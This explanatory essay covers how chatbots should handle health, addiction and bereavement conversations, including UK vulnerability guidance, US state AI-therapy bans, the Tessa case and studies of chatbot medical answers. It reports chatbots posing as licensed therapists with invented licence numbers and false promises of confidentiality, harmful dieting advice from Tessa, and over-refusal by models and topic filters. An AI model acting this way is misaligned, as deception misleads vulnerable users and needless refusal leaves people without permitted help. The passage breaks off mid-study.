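# How conversational AI should handle health, addiction and bereavement: exclusions, escalation to people, and records

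## What makes a conversation sensitive and what a chatbot can do in it

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language. It includes general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps, and the chat windows that banks, insurers and shops use to deal with customers. People talk to all of these about illness, addiction and deaths in the family. A conversation is sensitive when such a circumstance makes a bad answer or a sales pitch unusually harmful. The debate is about which subjects a chatbot should avoid, when it should involve a person, and what record a company should keep when somebody overrides those rules.

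Suppose a customer writes to an insurer's chatbot, "My mum died in March, I've started betting again, and I need to sort out her policy." The customer asks only for help with the policy, but also mentions a bereavement and what sounds like a relapse into gambling. Nothing in the message points to an emergency.

### Information, advice, treatment and persuasion

The chatbot could reply with information, which is the same for anyone who asks: which documents the insurer needs, how long a claim takes, who receives the money. Advice is a recommendation fitted to one person's situation. Here the chatbot might recommend that the customer, given the betting, ask a sister to hold the payout for a while. Treatment is meant to relieve the condition itself, usually over weeks or months, for instance by going through what happens in the hour before a bet and rehearsing something else to do. An addiction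 clinic provides treatment and has staff who assess the patient and notice when things get worse. Automated persuasion is output meant to change what a user believes, buys or does. An insurer's chatbot might suggest an investment product for the payout, or a companion app might coax the user to stay a little longer.

These categories overlap. "Most people in your position pay off their debts first" is phrased as information, but a customer with debts who is expecting a payout will hear it as advice. Persuasion can also serve the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the company's model to guide people in distress towards friends, family or a mental health professional. A complete ban on persuasion would prohibit this guidance because it tries to change what someone does, so any ban would have to be worded to prohibit sales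 pitches but allow referrals to a helpline.

### Vulnerability as circumstance and degree

British financial regulation offers a vocabulary for why the message to the insurer calls for care. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. Four drivers raise the risk:

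- Health: conditions or illnesses that affect a person's ability to carry out day-to-day tasks. The FCA lists addiction here, beside mental health conditions and severe or long-term illness.
- Life events: bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship, domestic abuse, new caring duties.
- Resilience: a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, because of debt, thin savings or having nobody to turn to.
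- Capability: little knowledge of money matters or little confidence with them, or weak literacy or digital skills.

The insurer's customer shows two of the four, health and life events, and regular betting could soon add the third. The FCA warns firms to expect this kind of overlap, for example when a bereavement leads to mental ill-health or low resilience. *Vulnerability*, from Britain's Gambling Commission, lists bereavement among the changes in circumstances that can leave a customer more exposed to gambling harm, and acknowledges that an operator will not always be able to tell when one has happened. The death and the betting may therefore be part of the same problem, though a single line of text is not enough to establish that.

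In all of this, vulnerability depends on a person's situation, and partly on the firm's own conduct, rather than on the type of person they are. A period of heightened vulnerability can be as short as a hospital stay or as long as years out of work, and the Gambling Commission adds that it can come and go. The FCA's figures show how much circumstances matter. In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. In October 2020, during the pandemic, a separate FCA panel survey put the share at 53%.

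The FCA also describes how such circumstances affect people's decisions. People are more stressed and distracted, and those facing a situation for the first time have no experience to draw on. Attitudes to risk also change, and people under stress often become more reckless or careless. Each of these effects makes people more susceptible to a sales pitch. The firm can add to the harm. The guidance describes a borrower who falls ill, gets no leeway on the mortgage, and turns to a more expensive lender to cover the gap.

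The degree of vulnerability matters as much as the circumstance, because the wide definition covers so many people. In May 2024 it covered 26.4 million people, or 49% of UK adults, down from 52% two years earlier, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). Barring everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability from using a chatbot would exclude about half of UK adults, and the FCA does not ask firms to do this. It treats vulnerability as a "spectrum of risk" that includes every customer, expects more care for those at higher risk, and points out that many people with these characteristics will come to no harm. It also suggests that firms avoid the word "vulnerable" when they talk to customers, who may not want the label.

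Most people do not volunteer what the insurer's customer did. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) drew on research with 1,500 consumers. Only four in ten of those with characteristics of vulnerability had ever told a financial provider about their circumstances, and 19% felt that their provider had encouraged them to. Firms that deal with customers mainly online found it especially hard to spot signs of vulnerability, and some have begun to use AI to look for them. If an insurer's chatbot processes only the clause about the policy, the insurer misses information that it would usually struggle to get.

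### Three settings

The same words call for different handling depending on where the customer types them.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT will talk about almost anything, but its operator (the company that offers it to the public) does not hold the mother's policy and has no claims department to pass the customer to. The people behind the system cannot take over a conversation either. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

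Financial rules are also limited here. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. The FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, and only 40% recognised that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose AI tool gave them investment advice. Hughes (2026), in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*, reports that the regulator is considering a review of whether its remit should grow.

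A companion chatbot exists for continuing social or emotional exchange, and a mental-health app for something closer to treatment. With either one, the next half hour of conversation would probably be about the betting, and the policy would be incidental. The user may come back every night, so the operator could learn a great deal about how the relapse is going. Some mental-health apps employ clinicians or coaches. A companion app may have no staff who could step in, and if its income depends on time spent talking, its operator has a commercial interest in keeping the user there.

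A customer-service bot has the narrowest job and usually the most support and oversight: the customer's records, a regulator, and staff who can speak to the customer by phone. The company that runs it also has something to sell. Customers may not know whether they are typing to an employee or a machine, because "webchat" can mean either. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025) reports a test by the Lending Standards Board, in which 190 mystery shoppers tried the webchats of ten providers and had markedly different experiences with employees than with machines.

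Even when a firm has staff, customers may not be able to reach them. In a survey covered in Financial Reporter's *Financial services leaders admit AI strategies risk harming vulnerable customers*, 41% of financial services leaders named reduced access to human support as a risk of AI, yet only 29% of organisations build a way to reach a person into their systems. Being able to reach a person probably matters more to the insurer's customer than how well the chatbot phrases its condolences.

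### What the chatbot can do

Escalation means involving another person, through referral, handover or alert. These three forms require very different things of the people concerned. The table lists them alongside the responses that involve nobody else.

| Response | Applied to the message about the policy | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The chatbot explains how to claim and passes over the death and the betting | The customer |
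| Answer within limits | It explains how to claim and acknowledges the death, but offers no products and no view on what to do with the money | The customer |
| Refer | It gives the details of a gambling helpline or a bereavement charity | The customer, who must make the contact |
| Hand over | It passes the conversation to a member of staff, who takes it on | The member of staff |
| Alert | It tells a third party, such as a parent or a contact the user has chosen, that the user may be at risk | The third party |
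| Refuse | It declines to discuss the matter | The customer, somewhere else |

Several of these work well together, so the insurer's chatbot could explain the claim, mention a helpline and offer to transfer the customer to a colleague in one reply. A referral costs the operator almost nothing, but it leaves all the effort to someone who may have little energy for it. A handover costs wages, which is one reason it is most common where a company already has trained staff, such as the specialist teams that handle all bereavement cases at some banks.

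The FCA's guidance includes an example of a handover that went well. A man who had stopped working because of serious illness asked a provider about equity release, which lets homeowners take money out of the value of their home. When he mentioned his health, the firm transferred him to a specialist team. The team explained his options without making him feel pressured, and he decided that the product was wrong for him. If the firm had refused to help, he would not have got the information he had asked for.

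Alerts belong mainly in products for young people. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to notify parents of dangerous chats, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. An alert would be hard to defend in the case of the insurer's customer, because an adult in no evident danger would find that a company had told a relative about the gambling.

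An exclusion is a rule that a system may not give advice, or may not persuade, in a named domain. When an operator applies an exclusion broadly, the system refuses to help users. How much help they lose depends on the rule's wording. A rule of "no advice on gambling" would still let the system help the customer with the claim form for their mother's policy, but "no conversations that mention gambling" would make it turn them away.

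### Four kinds of override

Operators cannot read every conversation, so they rely on flags, which are automatic marks that a conversation may be sensitive or dangerous. Software commonly scores each message and flags it when the score passes a threshold. An override is a decision not to do what a flag or rule calls for, and four different people can make one.

A reviewer can dismiss a flag. An employee at the insurer reads "I've started betting again", takes it for a passing remark and returns the chat to the ordinary queue.

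Staff can lift an exclusion. For example, an insurer might bar its chatbot from offering products to recently bereaved customers. If one of them has inherited a house and asks for cover on it, an adviser can let the quotation go ahead. This override helps the customer, because the rule would have left the house uninsured.

The operator can change the threshold for flagging a message. For example, if too many chats are reaching the bereavement team on Monday mornings, a manager might raise the score a message needs before the system flags it. A customer's message that would have been flagged before may then go unflagged, even though nobody has considered that customer's situation.

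The user can also decline help by saying, "I'm fine, it's just the policy." An adult is entitled to say that. The FCA starts from the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their choices, but adds that real circumstances can limit their ability to do so. It is debatable whether the chatbot should ask a second time, but asking a fifth time would be pestering.

The threshold change deserves the most suspicion of the four because it alters every later conversation and leaves no trace in any of them. Dismissing a flag or lifting an exclusion is an employee's decision about a single conversation.

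### How common the emergencies are

The best-known estimates of the frequency of sensitive conversations are those OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2025. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, or mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy. Around 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.05%, 0.01% and 0.03%.

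ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even small percentages represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some users show signs of both, so adding the figures would overstate the total. OpenAI made the estimates from its own data under its own definitions, and warned that they "may change materially". Because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement change the estimates a lot, and a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are in no danger.

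OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows people using the product more often and for a wider range of tasks. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and says fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Neither updates the 2025 shares of users at risk. If those shares have held while adoption spread, more users are now at risk.

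The insurer's customer would not appear in any of OpenAI's three categories, which leave out ordinary grief, gambling and physical illness. A flag tuned only to suicidal planning would miss the customer's message about the policy. The FCA's figure of 49% of adults and OpenAI's fraction of one per cent measure different populations in different ways, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much falls outside the emergencies.

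### Three positions

There are three main views on how to handle such messages. Some people would bar AI from therapy and leave treatment to qualified people. Others, including OpenAI, would let a chatbot answer on these subjects within limits, as long as it recognises danger and guides users towards human help. A third group would allow advice but ban selling, because a customer who is grieving or has started betting again will find it hard to resist a sales pitch.

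## The case for barring AI from therapy

People who would bar AI from therapy object first that a chatbot has no professional licence. A state checks the training of psychologists and addiction counsellors before they may take on clients. They then owe each client a duty of care, a legal obligation to treat them with reasonable skill, and those who harm a client can lose their licence or be sued. When Nevada passed its ban, the state's social workers complained in NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* about platforms that offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability.

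Illinois officials made a similar argument. In IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), Mario Treto, secretary of the department that licenses the state's therapists, says residents deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". The department cites a news report in which a therapy chatbot advised a fictional user who had given up drugs to take "a small hit of meth" to cope with the week. It also says the law will protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, a reason that has little to do with patients. *Illinois bans AI therapy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, emphasises this admission. The mixed motive is a reason to want evidence from outside the professions that benefit, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

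Supporters of a ban can point most easily to chatbots that pose as professionals. The Consumer Federation of America complained to regulators in every state about characters on Character.AI, a role-play and companion service, and on Meta's AI Studio. Some impersonated licensed therapists, gave invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A user who believes such a promise may disclose a relapse in messages that the company's staff are free to read. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that the deception in the marketing was "very obvious".

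A company that runs a chatbot can be sued, and in May 2026 Pennsylvania took one to court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks for an order to stop Character.AI's owner from practising medicine without a licence. The statute it relies on does not require proof that anyone was injured. But a chatbot still has no individual behind it who has accepted a professional standard, knows the client, and would have to stop practising if a licensing board said so. The case for a ban depends on whether holding the company liable could replace that individual's accountability.

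### What Illinois prohibits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or Public Act 104-0054, took effect in August 2025. Its central clause forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. It expressly covers therapy offered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but also applies to unlicensed humans. The law firm Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) advises companies that employ health coaches to check whether the coaches' work counts as therapy.

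The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The licensed professionals it covers include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, psychiatric nurses, music therapists and certified alcohol and drug counsellors, so the ban clearly applies to addiction treatment. It is less clear whether the ban applies to support for ordinary grief, because a bereaved person may have no disorder to diagnose or treat, but a grief service could still aim to "improve" their mental health. The Act does not cover advice about physical illness.

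A second clause restricts the professionals themselves. They may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication";
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication is a wide category that includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only in "a clinical or professional setting". A clinic's therapists could therefore be in breach if the clinic's chatbot consoles a client. A general assistant that consoles the same person at home probably falls outside the definition.

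Professionals may still use AI for administration, such as appointments and billing, and for what the Act calls supplementary support, such as keeping notes or finding outside services for a client. They remain fully responsible for whatever the software produces. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get specific consent. A client's click on general terms of use does not count as consent.

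The Act has three exemptions. The first covers religious counselling that is explicitly faith-based and not presented as clinical. The second covers peer support, in which people who have lived through mental illness or recovered from substance use offer encouragement without clinical intervention. The third covers self-help and educational material that is open to the public and does not claim to be therapy. The blogger levon003 concludes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that spiritual chatbots and AI-written peer support remain legal. That seems doubtful, because the definitions refer to clergy and to "individuals with lived experience", and software is neither. The self-help exemption gives developers more room. Meditation apps such as Calm remain available, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025).

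After a hearing, the department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The Act itself gives an injured client no new right to sue, which is odd given how much its supporters stress accountability.

### Bans on therapy and bans on claims

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Most of these states prohibit companies from providing therapy by AI, whatever they call the product, but Tennessee prohibits only the claim that an AI system is, or can act as, a mental health professional. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho passed a law on such claims in the same week as Tennessee, so a consistent count would include both states or neither. Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning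 them.

| State | In force | Providing therapy by AI | Claiming to provide it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Barred if the system is "specifically programmed" for it | Barred, even by implication | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Barred unless a licensed professional conducts it | Advertising barred | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Barred unless a mental health professional provides it | Advertising barred | Consumer protection remedies, including private lawsuits |
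| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Barred unless a licensed professional conducts it | Advertising barred | Stated only for breaches of confidentiality |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Not addressed | Barred | Up to $5,000 per violation, and private lawsuits |

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars providers from calling an AI system, or any avatar within it, a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The definition of that care includes counselling for gambling addiction, which does not appear in the Illinois Act. Nevada is also stricter than Illinois with clinicians, who may use AI only for administrative work.

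Rhode Island's legislature copied the central clause of Illinois's law almost word for word but loosened much of the rest. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) to June 22. The act allows a clinician to let AI communicate with a patient if the clinician and patient have an established relationship and the patient consents. It exempts tools cleared by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The clinician is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but "not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". This weakens the argument from accountability, because a clinician whose supervised chatbot gives a patient a dangerous reply can blame the vendor, and the act sets no penalty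 for the vendor.

Vermont also departs from the licensing argument, but differently: it in effect requires a human but not a licence. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a mental health professional, but its definition includes unlicensed psychotherapists and "any other professional who provides mental health services". The act is firmer about remedies, since both the attorney general and private parties can sue a company that breaks the rule.

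According to LexBlog (2026), Senator Page Walley, who sponsored the Tennessee law, wanted to make clear that only humans can act as qualified mental health professionals. Another senator, Bo Watson, objected that the words "develops or deploys" could cover the makers of AI systems as well as the businesses that use them. The law allows a chatbot to coach someone through a gambling relapse, as long as nobody presents it as a professional.

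### Tessa, 2022–2023

Supporters of these laws can point to an earlier failure. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave weight-loss tips to a woman with a history of eating disorders.

Tessa's designers had built the chatbot to help prevent eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes an introduction and eight scripted conversations, on subjects such as body image, exercise and bingeing, for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers screened out applicants who already had one and gave them details of NEDA's helpline.

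Prewritten replies still went wrong. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. The script's next line praised the user for recognising a moment of confidence. The team spent up to 60 hours over six months reading transcripts to catch such errors. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, and chose better replies using software that classed each comment as positive, negative or unsure. They found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* notes that Tessa later did well in a randomised trial.

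In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told its helpline volunteers it would close the line after more than 20 years and begin to "pivot" to Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot that May. It gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit, the kind of advice she said fuels the illness. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots.

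The organisations then disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had changed the chatbot without approval, but Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered the change. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Thompson as saying that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such comments before. Yet Rauws told reporters that NEDA had flagged a generated answer earlier in the year, and NEDA had passed on a complaint about dieting language in October 2022. The Conversation reports that two of the researchers behind Tessa had said it was never meant to replace a helpline.

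Tessa is better evidence for the argument about accountability than for the claim that software cannot do the work. The version that clinical researchers wrote and checked line by line seems to have become reasonably safe. The trouble began after a vendor changed the product and NEDA promoted it to people whom the designers had deliberately screened out. Nobody who could have lost a licence over the new answers had approved them. A few screenshots cannot show how often Tessa gave bad advice, and the Illinois Act might not have stopped it, because NEDA could have presented a prevention programme as self-help material.

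### Chatbots that never claim to be therapists

Many people who want support turn to ChatGPT or Character.AI and never open a therapy app. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that bans like the one in Illinois do not address this use.

Suppose the insurer's customer asks ChatGPT every evening for a month to help them through the hour before they usually bet. In substance, this is addiction treatment. Tennessee's law would not apply, because nobody has claimed that ChatGPT is a professional. In Nevada, OpenAI could argue that it did not program ChatGPT, a general assistant, specifically for counselling, though a lawyer for the state might cite the company's own account of training the model to respond to distress. In Illinois, the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI is providing a service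 "to treat" anyone.

Developers of dedicated apps may also try to avoid the ban by relabelling their products. Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, another law firm's guidance, advises them not to market products as "therapy" unless a licensed professional will supervise their use. Defenders of the Illinois ban can answer that its central clause depends on what a service is for, so an app built to treat depression would still break the law if it were called a "wellness coach". Orrick also thinks the Act appears to stop chatbots from dealing directly with users, but it ties that prohibition to clinical or professional settings.

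This reply seems sound for apps built as therapy but weak for general assistants. Rhode Island's legislators apparently saw the gap, since they passed a separate act on companion chatbots in the same month. From January 2027, companion chatbots must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, whether or not the product is called therapy (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots*, 2026; Nixon Peabody).

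### The clause on detecting emotions

Illinois professionals may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Software that flags possible suicidal intent does something very close to that. As levon003 points out, the clause could cover ordinary moderation filters in an online community run by mental health professionals, as well as tools that analyse session transcripts. It also seems to cover the fix Tessa's designers made, which classified the tone of each comment.

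The Illinois clause applies only to licensed professionals, so it does not stop OpenAI or a companion app from scanning for danger. Perversely, a clinic may be unable to use software that warns a therapist about a client's messages between appointments, while a company with no clinicians can run the same software freely. Rhode Island left the clause out when it borrowed from Illinois, and its companion act requires systems to detect suicidal expressions. Illinois could fix the problem by adding an exception for safety monitoring, without changing the rest of the ban.

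### Moving to other tools

A ban might also push people towards something worse. Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, stopped letting people in Illinois create profiles after the state's law passed. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* points to a shortage of professional therapy. People who cannot find a therapist can still use ChatGPT. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* says Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment, a claim that depends on trials of therapy chatbots.

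Supporters have a fair answer to part of this objection. People tend to trust a product sold as therapy more than a general assistant, and may put off seeing a professional because they believe they already have one. Nevada's law also requires the state to publish information about licensed care and free or low-cost help. But publishing information does not create appointments, and neither Illinois's law nor Nevada's funds more therapists. The bans offer little to people who cannot afford treatment or face a long wait, and the objection is strongest for them.

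### Enforcement so far

No fines under the Illinois Act appear to have been reported in its first 16 months. Ash's withdrawal is a visible effect, but it shows only that one company chose to leave. Elsewhere, officials have used older laws. The Texas attorney general, for example, investigated whether technology companies' chatbots were providing mental health services without proper accreditation (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

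Pennsylvania's lawsuit does not seem to have produced a ruling yet, and it did not quickly change what other companies' chatbots would say. A month after the state filed it, a Spotlight PA reporter tested popular companion and role-play chatbots and found that characters on five sites claimed to be licensed doctors and gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The reporter sometimes had to write the description that made a character a doctor, so the test shows that the safeguards were weak but not how often users meet such characters by accident.

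Researchers could measure the effects of the new laws because the laws started on different dates and most states have none. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Maine's law as taking effect on July 29, 2026 and Colorado's on August 12. A useful study would follow people who lost access to an app like Ash and compare them with similar users in a state without a ban. The case for the bans would be much stronger if most of the people who lost access found a therapist or did no worse without the app, but the bans would be hard to defend on safety grounds if those people moved to general assistants and had more crises.

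Such a study would not settle the argument about accountability, because someone could accept that a chatbot helps most users and still insist that a person be accountable when it harms someone. The relevant evidence would come from court cases, which can show whether people harmed by a chatbot can win compensation from its operator, and whether a court can make the operator change or withdraw the product, as a licensing board can stop a therapist from practising.

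## The case for letting AI answer within limits

AI companies, and the clinicians who side with them, argue first that a ban would turn away people who already ask AI about their health. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI says that one in four ChatGPT users sends a health question every week and that over 40 million people send one every day. Many of them have nobody better to ask. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that the global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and that in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care.

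The shortage is less severe in some places than supporters suggest. In England, according to the same article, the median NHS talking-therapy service starts treatment 21 days after referral. But someone whose heart is racing at two in the morning can't wait three weeks to find out whether to go to hospital, and has to guess if the chatbot refuses to discuss the symptom.

People can support this position without defending everything chatbots now do. They can agree that no chatbot should claim a licence and still object to laws that stop a chatbot from answering even if it claims no licence. Their case depends on how good the answers are and whether the limits hold in practice.

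### Why people turn to a chatbot in a crisis

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, recruiting them through the charity Mental Health America in May and June 2025. About two thirds of the respondents had turned to ChatGPT. The team also interviewed 16 experts (six practising clinicians and ten advocates).

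Only four respondents were actively suicidal when they turned to a chatbot. For 40%, the trigger for the crisis was something painful involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or, in one case, a father's death. Another 28% had an existing condition that was getting worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general.

A third of respondents feared that other people would judge them. Almost as many (32%) could not reach a professional or a friend at that moment, including some who had a regular therapist, and 26% did not want to be a burden. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, so telling them to talk to someone they trusted would have been poor advice at the time.

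Of the respondents, 44% wanted to vent, 19% asked for advice about their circumstances and 11% wanted facts, so most did not ask for anything like treatment. Afterwards, 60% took a step that research supports: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent said the repetition was frustrating. This counts against restricting chatbots to giving out helpline numbers.

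The experts were warier of advice than the users. One clinician wanted chatbots to suggest public resources that fit the person's circumstances and to avoid "therapeutic advice". An advocate for people with obsessive compulsive disorder warned that reassurance can feed the compulsion to seek more of it. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should be a bridge to other people, for example by helping a user work out whom to contact and practise what to say.

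The survey is much better evidence of why people choose chatbots than of whether chatbots help. Everyone in it had already chosen to use one, and four in five were satisfied. People whose chatbot made things worse may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes describing the experience. The researchers had no transcripts and no comparison group, and five of them work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.

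### How the limits work

A chatbot that answers within limits may give general information and some advice, but it does not diagnose or decide a dose. It asks questions before it advises and urges the person to get care when their symptoms warrant it.

Suppose a man who has drunk heavily for years asks a chatbot how to quit this weekend. The chatbot can tell him that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. It should ask how much he drinks and whether he has ever had a seizure after stopping. If he asks how many of his wife's sedatives would ease the withdrawal, it should leave that decision to a doctor. If he is already shaking and confused, it should first tell him to get emergency help.

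In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 888 chatbot answers. The paper's example of an answer lacking vital information is a reply to a similar question about quitting drinking. Some of the answers the physicians criticised show what happens when a limit fails.

| Limit | Question | What went wrong |
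|---|---|---|
| Give sound general information | How do you get mucus out of a child's throat? | GPT-4o suggested water and herbal tea without saying that these are unsafe for infants |
| Do not diagnose | How do I know if it's heartburn? | GPT-4o listed signs that could falsely reassure someone having a heart attack |
| Ask before advising | What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed? | All four chatbots did badly on a question where the stage of pregnancy matters |
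| Urge care when needed | What should I do after miscarriage? | Gemini gave no warning about when to go to an emergency department |

In its answer about miscarriage, Gemini acknowledged the loss and suggested ways to heal emotionally and memorialise the pregnancy, but it left out the follow-up scan that checks for retained tissue, which can cause sepsis. A reader might well have found the reply kind and thorough.

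Limits can also lead a chatbot to refuse to answer. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a study in which mental health professionals rated answers from three models, all now superseded. GPT-4 was the safest overall, but in roughly a third of its responses it declined to answer and recommended a professional instead. Llama 3.3 got the highest ratings for overall quality. A developer who trains only for the safety rating may produce a chatbot that declines to help people.

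Researchers have paid much less attention to this failure than to dangerous answers, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5*. The paper examines a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters for whole topics, including biology and chemistry. These filters pass matching requests to another model, and an ordinary question about medicines could plausibly trigger them.

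Disclaimers are a poor substitute for judgement about urgency. If every answer carries the same sentence about seeing a doctor, a user with chest pain can't tell from it how urgently they need help. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* uses a better measure. It sorts 227 real patient queries by urgency and grades 908 answers on a five-point scale from no disclaimer to urgent advice. A good chatbot would give stronger advice as the danger rises, and little or no disclaimer for a cold.

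### Answers about physical health

In the study by Draelos and colleagues, fifteen physicians rated chatbot answers to 222 questions about general medicine, women's health and children's health, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They judged 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama 3.1. The share of answers that could harm a patient ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

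*npj Digital Medicine* published these results in February 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in late 2024. The four companies have since replaced all the models, so the percentages do not measure the error rates of current chatbots. Only one physician rated each answer, and nobody measured how often physicians give unsafe replies to the same questions.

The chatbots' most common fault was that, with rare exceptions, they answered at once without asking any questions. Newer products may have the same fault. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, makes the same criticism of them and says chatbots must get much better at asking for details that patients do not know are relevant.

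*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study with 1,298 participants, based on ten medical scenarios. When researchers gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked.

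This result undermines any claim that a model with excellent exam scores will make its users good at judging their own symptoms. But the control group did no better with its own sources, so the study gives no reason to think a ban would have led these participants to better decisions.

The main 2026 test of a consumer product examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January. Users can upload medical records and connect data from apps such as Apple Health, and OpenAI says more than 260 physicians gave input over two years. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine and tested each under 16 sets of circumstances, producing 960 answers. They compared the chatbot's urgency assessments with the judgement of three physicians.

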